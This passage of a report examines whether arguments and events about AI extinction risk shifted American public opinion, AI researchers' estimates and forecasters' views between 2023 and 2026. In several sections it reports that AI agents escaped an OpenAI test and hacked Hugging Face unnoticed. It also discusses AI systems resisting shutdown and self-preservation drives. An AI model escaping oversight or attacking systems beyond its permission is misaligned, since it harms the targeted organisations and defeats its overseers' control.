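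Gallup's figures followed a similar pattern. The share who thought AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Fading attention fits this fall and recovery better than a shrinking pool of people left to persuade. If that pool were shrinking and everyone already convinced stayed convinced, concern would level off rather than fall. The recovery may also have come from people who had worried in 2023 rather than from new converts, but only surveys that follow the same individuals could establish that.

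The latest polling on extinction again shows a political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the same people called themselves liberal throughout, a net shift of about a third of those who were unconcerned in 2023 (19 points out of 58) would account for the rise. Running out of people to convince can't explain why there was so little change among conservatives, since more than half of them remained unconcerned.

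Party loyalty may explain part of it. Trump has championed fast AI development, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump may come to distrust the technology without hearing any new argument about it. Conservatives may discount the warnings because they trust him. An advocate's next message could then work well on one half of the country and barely at all on the other, and the average effect would not describe either half.

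Concern about ordinary harms has grown in several repeated surveys. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults, which found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Pew found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Since 2020, Research!America (2026) has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's tremendous potential and one about risks such as job loss and data abuse. The share choosing the statement about risks rose from about 33% to 49%.

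People are less worried about their own jobs. The share of workers who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose 7 points in a year, but only to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

In Britain, YouGov has asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first year, but YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) recorded a sudden jump after six years of tracking. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, and argues that advocates should talk about jobs and children instead. It cites the British government's 2023 tracker and its own 2025 survey for the claim that about 60% of people worry about losing control of AI and that this share has held steady.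 The American extinction series fitted that description in November 2025, when it was still no higher than in early 2023. The earlier jump in Britain and the later one among American liberals don't fit it.

### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on September 13 to 15, just after Amodei published his essay. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total seeing at least a moderate risk was 63%, and it was somewhat higher among Harris voters (70%) than Trump voters (60%).

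The company asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reported that the share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% to 65% across these countries and the United States. An average of 12% considered destruction almost certain, so Americans were unusually likely to give the most extreme answer.

Quinnipiac's poll, published on September 30, found a higher figure, with 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. On this measure, advocates have only the 25% who were not so concerned or not concerned at all left to convince.

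In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be bad. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% considered safe development more important than staying ahead of other countries. These findings can both be true, because someone can want both safety and a lead over other countries, and still choose safety when a pollster forces a choice.

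Support for rules was stronger still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined who holds such views, using the 2023 wave of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which covers attitudes to AI's risks and moral status. People who saw more risk were more likely to favor slower development and outright bans, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations from one year, so they don't establish that making people more worried would make them want a ban.

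If that pattern still holds, distrust of AI companies helps the advocates of regulation. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. However, people apparently find these leaders' warnings more believable than their promises. About half of the Politico sample thought that leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing.

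### Whether concern lasted

Polls from October 2026 offer some evidence that concern persisted, but they asked different questions. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In a January Fox News poll, 59% of voters had said AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the 5-point difference could easily be due to the change of pollster.

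In another October poll, by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 57% said AI was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These figures show that concern did not collapse within weeks of the September news, but detecting a modest decline would require Quinnipiac or Public First to repeat its September question.

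### How much the wording matters

Quinnipiac's 73% and the ABC poll's 33% are only weeks apart, so the gap probably reflects the different questions rather than a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and its 73% includes those who were somewhat concerned. The ABC poll's 33% includes only people who said the risk of extinction was high. A person who thinks the chance is 5% might easily be concerned but not call the risk high.

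The shares of people giving the strongest answers are much closer together. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, and in the Politico poll, 37% called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, both near the ABC poll's 33%. So about a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and roughly another third accept it in a milder form. Advocates who want more people to agree that there is a risk are approaching a ceiling effect, where further gains look small because most people already agree. They have more room to persuade people that the risk is high, since about two-thirds of Americans don't yet hold that view.

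YouGov's extinction question is also ambiguous. A commenter discussing *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that "how concerned" can refer either to how likely an outcome is or to how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably say they are very concerned because extinction would be so terrible. If a campaign then raised their estimate to one in ten, their answer would stay the same, and the poll wouldn't show the hundredfold change in belief.

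In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, in response to a question that did not mention AI. In June 2025, 43% had said the same about AI. Some respondents may be expressing a general unease about technology that did not come from arguments about AI.

The choice of answers offered also affects the results. Public First gave people two options, and 48% chose to pause AI development because AI is already good enough, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Supporters of a pause and supporters of slower development could each cite one of these polls as proof of public support.

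### Where AI ranks

Many people are concerned about AI, but far fewer consider it a top problem. In June 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States) on the world's problems. The use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centers. The survey measures what staff believed about voters, but those beliefs affect how much time a lawmaker gives to AI. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) describes a July Pew survey of 3,554 adults, in which voters mostly wanted candidates to talk about prices and affordability.

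By the end of October, seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, news coverage had had time to change voters' priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top three. AI was not among them, despite months of alarming news and a majority worried about human survival.

One reason may be that people see AI more as a problem for society than for themselves. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults. Of these, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. In the ABC poll a year later, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally.

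Many voters also encounter AI through local disputes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, and 21% named job loss. If voters give AI higher priority because of these concerns, legislators could respond by regulating data centers and electricity prices, and AI safety advocates might mistake that for progress on safety.

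In a conversation published by The Argument, an American political magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change AI's salience. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had long found that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only when the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. By this account, persuasion can be useful even while salience is low. After a disaster, voters who already believe that AI is dangerous may blame the companies, while those who had never considered the danger might think it was just an accident.

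### What moved opinion

The table lists the main events with the closest poll results from before and after each one, using the same question both times. But the question or period differs from row to row, so the changes can't be ranked by size.

| Event | What people said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | More concerned than excited | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) |
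| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
| News of teenage suicides linked to chatbots, August 2025 | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Company insiders' warnings, September 2026 | Negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

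The largest jump followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI system. But the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk* came out during the same months, and Pew's yearly surveys can't show whether people worried because they had used ChatGPT or because famous scientists had called AI dangerous.

YouGov's extinction question is a better test of the statement's effect, because YouGov asked it both before and after the statement. Concern did not rise between the two surveys, which counts against a lasting effect on the American public, although a brief rise in June could have faded by November. The April survey also came only days after the pause letter, which may already have alarmed the people who were easiest to alarm. In Britain, YouGov linked the 10-point jump to the year's headlines about AI, including coverage of the statement.

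Search data suggest that these warnings led few people to look for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the statement and an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose sharply when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to harms they can picture happening to someone they love.

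That conclusion is plausible for searches about regulation, but searches don't measure belief. Someone who hears on the evening news that AI might cause extinction has no need to search for it, while a parent worried about a child has a practical reason to look something up. Search charts also usually scale interest to its peak, so one large spike can make earlier interest look negligible. Because the data end in 2025, they can't show whether Coxon's resignation changed the pattern.

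The break-in at Hugging Face was the first widely reported case of AI agents escaping their developer's control and attacking another company. It was a small example of the loss of control that critics had for years called speculative. In July 2026, agents escaped a controlled test OpenAI was running and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Neither company knew at first. In September, The Express Tribune reported that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

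Yet Americans were no more likely to expect harm in their daily lives in September than in March, possibly because a hacked software company has little to do with most people's daily lives. The incident may have changed their views on extinction, but Quinnipiac had no earlier result to compare with its 73% on the survival question. Nor can the incident explain the rise from 44% to 55% in the share expecting harm in their daily lives, which happened months before it.

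Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society, often enough to compare opinion after the summer's events with opinion after the autumn's. The share who said yes rose from 36% in August, after the break-in, to 39% in September, after the insiders' warnings, the highest figure to that point. But with samples of about 1,277 people, two polls can differ by almost 4 points by chance. The rise might be real, and might even understate the warnings' effect, since the question is about AI's impact now and the warnings were about the future. By itself, it is weak evidence that a post with 170 million views changed the public's mind.

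Product use complicates all of these comparisons. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened, which suggests that using AI makes people distrust it. However, AI users are not a random group. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one, a far more hopeful view than the public's. But in April 2023, YouGov had found frequent users more concerned about extinction (63%) than people who didn't use AI (37%). Those early users may have been enthusiasts who had read more about the dangers. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI did not change.

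Events and advocacy are even harder to separate, because the effect of each depends on the other. Coxon's resignation was both news and an attempt to persuade. The escape of OpenAI's agents might have interested only security specialists if nobody had spent the previous decade arguing that AI systems could slip out of human control. Amodei's essay would probably have drawn less attention in a quieter summer. If concern rises after an incident that advocates explain to the public, the rise can't be meaningfully divided between the incident and the explanation.

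Most campaigns are also too small for a national poll to detect. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the campaign that wins over 80,000 people for $400,000 would move national opinion by 0.03 percentage points. Even winning over a million people would move it by less than 0.4 points, about a tenth of the difference that chance can produce between two ordinary polls. A campaign could therefore be very cost-effective without detectably changing Pew's yearly figures. To measure its effect, the organizers would need to run it in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then poll both groups.

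## AI researchers and forecasters: surveys, interviews and long debates

Advocates have been making their case to AI researchers for longer than to anyone else. If arguments lose their effect as an audience gets used to them, researchers should be among the first to stop responding.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three. In 2022 the group invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people replied. In October 2023 it invited authors from six conferences and journals, offered each $50 and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, which was somewhat lower than in 2016.

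In each wave, respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability of extinction or a comparable disempowerment of humanity. The table draws on the paper and its preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

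| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median probability | – | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean probability | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
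| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

ChatGPT, the pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk* all came out between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, and concern jumped among the American public. Researchers noticed how fast AI was improving and moved their forecast for when machines would surpass people 13 years earlier, but their estimates of catastrophe did not rise. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by 10 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The steady averages on the direct question are weaker evidence. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so a change of almost 4 percentage points in the true mean, in either direction, could have gone undetected.

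Opinion on what to do about the risk changed more, and most of that change came before 2022. Support for giving safety research more priority rose by 19 points in six years, then by only 2 the next year. AI Impacts asks about priority relative to the current level, so if companies and governments were already doing more safety research by 2023, a steady 70% means that researchers wanted more of it than before. The smaller rise may therefore not be a ceiling effect. An advocate who looked only at the median risk estimate would have missed this change in opinion. Advocates can't claim all the credit for it, because AI itself improved a great deal in those years.

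The median can also stay the same when some researchers change their minds. Half of those who answered the direct question in 2023 gave a probability of 5% or less, while a minority gave far higher figures that pulled the mean up to 16.2%. A campaign that raised the most worried researchers' estimates from 30% to 60% would not have changed the median. The estimates are also imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. People who work with probabilities every day are probably more consistent, but some may use 5% to mean "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out".

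Concern among researchers is also older than the campaigns. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a 1973 report by the AI researcher Donald Michie on a poll about an eventual takeover by intelligent machines. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

The response rate was low, and a reader of AI Impacts' summary objected that unworried researchers may never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A large bias therefore seems unlikely. A smaller one might distort the level of concern, but it would distort the trend only if it changed from wave to wave.

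In October 2025, Grace said the results of the 2024 wave were coming soon. Alexander cites a 2024 survey, possibly this one, in which over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power. The share in 2023 was 41% to 51%, depending on the wording, so that would be a modest rise if the questions matched. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human researchers.

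After the events of that summer, the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey of 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, although most saw the main dangers in how people use AI and how its spread affects society. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster. Sampling error alone would not explain a gap this large, but the different question or a self-selected sample might.

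### Familiarity and concern

Researchers may know that some people fear AI but not know their reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those on the mailing list. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and much of the case for existential risk depends on it.

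The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Among those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, Ruthenis gave up on researchers too early, since many of them would have heard the conclusion without the argument, and a clear explanation could still persuade them.

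The correlation is weak evidence for that reading. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people called catastrophic risks overstated. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship. They know the vocabulary because they chose to work on the danger, and even a group that small could produce much of the correlation. Worried people outside the field also have more reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues raise this doubt about a similar result of their own. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction a median probability of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%.

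Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence reasonably well, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field ran a small experiment that could have helped show whether knowledge creates concern. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a passage by Stuart Russell on the danger of giving AI the wrong goals, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article on the misuse of AI that mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction. If knowledge creates concern, people who read a warning should have become more worried than those who read the *Wired* article. Concern rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and the *Wired* readers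 responded much like the others.

This result does not rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. People also learn far less from a five-minute text than from the months of study that make safety researchers familiar with the subject.

The choice of text may matter more for researchers than for other audiences. Field reports that Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in March 2022, presented them with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written by and for people in their field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. In Field's experiment, too, readers found the passage by Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing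 of the four passages. One reader dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

But researchers who find a text more convincing may not change their minds, and they may like technical papers partly because those papers make milder claims. The preference is consistent with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 55% of researchers thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher who believes this has little reason to listen to a philosopher, but might listen to a colleague whose experiments they respect.

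Field drew up a list of common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and asked the 111 experts about them. On average, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. Both objections have since become weaker. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers thought human-level AI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and the company did not notice at first. The same argument that failed to persuade a researcher in 2022 might therefore persuade them now.

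### Eight weeks of argument

Five minutes of reading may be too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has given participants far more time. Its 2022 persuasion tournament brought together experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

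The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed even more strongly, for a project in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

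The median skeptic gave this a 0.10% chance at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group came down. In terms of odds, however, both groups changed by a comparable amount. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' before the debate and still about 210 times afterward.

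Argument may not have caused even that change. Many participants gave other reasons for changing their forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This makes it harder to measure persuasion by risk estimates, because if advocates convince a government to act, a well-informed researcher may reasonably conclude that catastrophe has become less likely. The lower estimates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey might partly have the same cause, although nothing in the published results confirms it.

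Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort or understanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could act autonomously and resist attempts to shut it down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average. For example, a skeptic who starts at 1% and considers a fairly informative crux with a 20% chance of coming true might go up to 3.4% if it does and down to 0.4% if it doesn't. Both are large changes in odds, but neither brings the skeptic close to 25%.

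The remaining disagreement was partly about how the world works. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. They also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. When the institute asked instead about the next thousand years, and included severe harms short of extinction, the two groups gave much closer estimates, with a median of 30% among skeptics and 40% in the concerned group.

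Many skeptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. An advocate who spent 80 hours failing to raise such a person's estimate could overlook that they already agreed on what governments should do.

The project was a severe but unusual test of direct argument. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so its results reflect the most settled opinions rather than typical ones. It had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, and it ended three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The participants thought that respected peers changing their minds would be strong evidence, probably because it would suggest that something important had been discovered. A skeptic who ignored the arguments in 2023 might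 respond to peers changing their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), can track such changes because it surveys a standing group of forecasters repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts include economists and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists, so they are a different group from the concerned experts of 2023. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, held in the summer of 2025.

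In late spring 2026, the institute also asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The panelists answered before the Hugging Face break-in became public and before the insiders' warnings in September. If the institute repeats the question, it can see whether those events shifted forecasts in a way that eight weeks of argument did not.

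### Letters and resignations

Signing a letter or leaving a job takes more commitment than answering a survey, so it can show how seriously researchers take their estimates. But people sign for different reasons. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes several signatories of the July 2026 letter. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI pointed to how far AI had come in four years, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, warned that society might not be ready for the pace. Neither statement mentions extinction. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that executives also signed, which probably made it safer for their employees to sign.

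Jacob Coxon gave up more, and he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, rather than on safety. That makes his resignation better evidence of concern among the people who make AI more capable, but it doesn't show whether an argument, an incident or something he saw at work convinced him. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is less surprising, because his job is to study the danger. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called it a personal view and said the risk from present models was low.

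Others spoke up within about a day of Coxon's post. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as agreeing that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Turner had worked on preventing that outcome, so he presumably accepted the risk long before September. This looks more like Granovetter's threshold model than persuasion, with Coxon making it easier for people to say in public what they already thought.

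Coxon also compared his two former employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but "are locked in a race to get there first" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If he is right, direct argument can still help at OpenAI, but an agreement that binds competitors might do much more than another good argument at Anthropic. This is one man's impression, but Anthropic employees signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees.

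Other experts remained unconvinced after the September warnings, for reasons similar to those of the skeptics in 2023. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could handle the many delicate steps of making a deadly virus. Khlaaf wants claims she can test and Xing would need a convincing account of the biology, so more resignations would not answer either of them.

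### Returns that surveys would miss

The events of 2023 gave AI risk more publicity than any single campaign could buy, yet the typical researcher's estimate stayed at 5%. This is evidence against spending more on general publicity to raise researchers' estimates. It is much weaker evidence about personal conversations or new experiments, which reach too few people to affect the averages.

AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers in 2023. Suppose advocates held long conversations with 1,000 of them and doubled the odds each person gave to catastrophe, from a 5% chance to about 9.5%. The mean estimate across all 18,459 would rise by a quarter of a percentage point. Even with 1,300 answers in each survey wave, AI Impacts could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 1.8 points.

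AI Impacts could measure such an effect by offering a randomly chosen group of the researchers on its list a conversation with a colleague in their field who takes the risk seriously. Six months later, it would survey everyone on the list, including those who declined. It should ask about safety research and limits on AI development as well as the probability of extinction, because researchers' views on what to do have changed more than their estimates of the risk. It should also ask whether they would still support those limits if rival companies ignored them.

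## Experiments that present the argument directly

Most experiments that put the case for AI risk to people and measure their response are small, and several have no comparison group.

### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarized the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

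Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 moving up, 6 moving down and 54 staying in the same range. The table groups these respondents by how much they said they had already heard about the arguments, and omits one who had heard nothing.

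| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event moved people who had heard a little roughly four times as far as people who had heard a great deal. The experts' figure of −4 depends on two people. If each dropped by one range near the middle of the scale, that would account for the whole change, and two such drops could easily happen by chance.

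A ceiling effect, in which the well-informed started too high to move up much, probably explains only a small part of the pattern. Familiarity and starting estimates were not significantly correlated, and starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved. On average, the well-informed had about as much room to move up as the newcomers. A ceiling could still have held some of them back, for example if half started near 95% and half near 5%.

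The ceiling matters more for the survey's other main question, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed, so agreement could rise by at most 7 points, and it rose by 3. Strong agreement had more room to rise and went from 73% to 85%.

A likelier explanation is that newcomers heard more that was new to them, which would fit Coppock's view of persuasion. But the pattern would also fit Ruthenis's claim that informed people resist direct argument. The survey didn't record which arguments each person had heard before, so it can't separate the two explanations. Still, of the people who had already heard a great deal, seven moved up and only one moved down, so direct argument had not stopped working on them.

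The pattern may also be partly an artifact, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, and people who learned nothing might have overestimated it. That would produce a link between low familiarity and large shifts even if familiarity made no difference.

The share of attendees who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, which implies a persuasion rate of roughly 18%. That would be slightly better than the door-to-door canvassing in New Haven, but it is probably higher than such a talk would achieve elsewhere. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and agreed with the priority statement far more often than American voters had in a 2023 poll (70%) or Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey (about 40%). There was also no comparison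 group, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some may have reported more worry because they felt they ought to after a talk about extinction. Anonymous answers reduce this demand effect but don't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a stake in the result.

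### One paragraph at a time

Much shorter arguments have much smaller effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls from 2024 that covered about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from around 24%.

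Surprisingly, so many people became less worried after reading an argument for worry that some of them probably weren't reacting to the argument. Depending on the version, people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range, and the answers of those with a slider changed much more in both directions. Hitting the same spot twice on a slider is hard, so part of that change was noise.

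One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it only said that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Eight of the ten real arguments did more than the decoy to raise readers' assessment of the risk, yet readers found only two of them more compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognize a good argument. That may be too harsh, because only about 45 people read each argument, so chance could easily change the rankings, and someone paid to read a paragraph may rate it on how clearly it is written. But the result does suggest that how compelling people find a message about AI risk is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

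In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often while describing the argument as fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This is a small comparison between separate rounds. But in a real campaign the public will also hear from opponents, so an experiment with a one-sided text probably overstates what that text would achieve.

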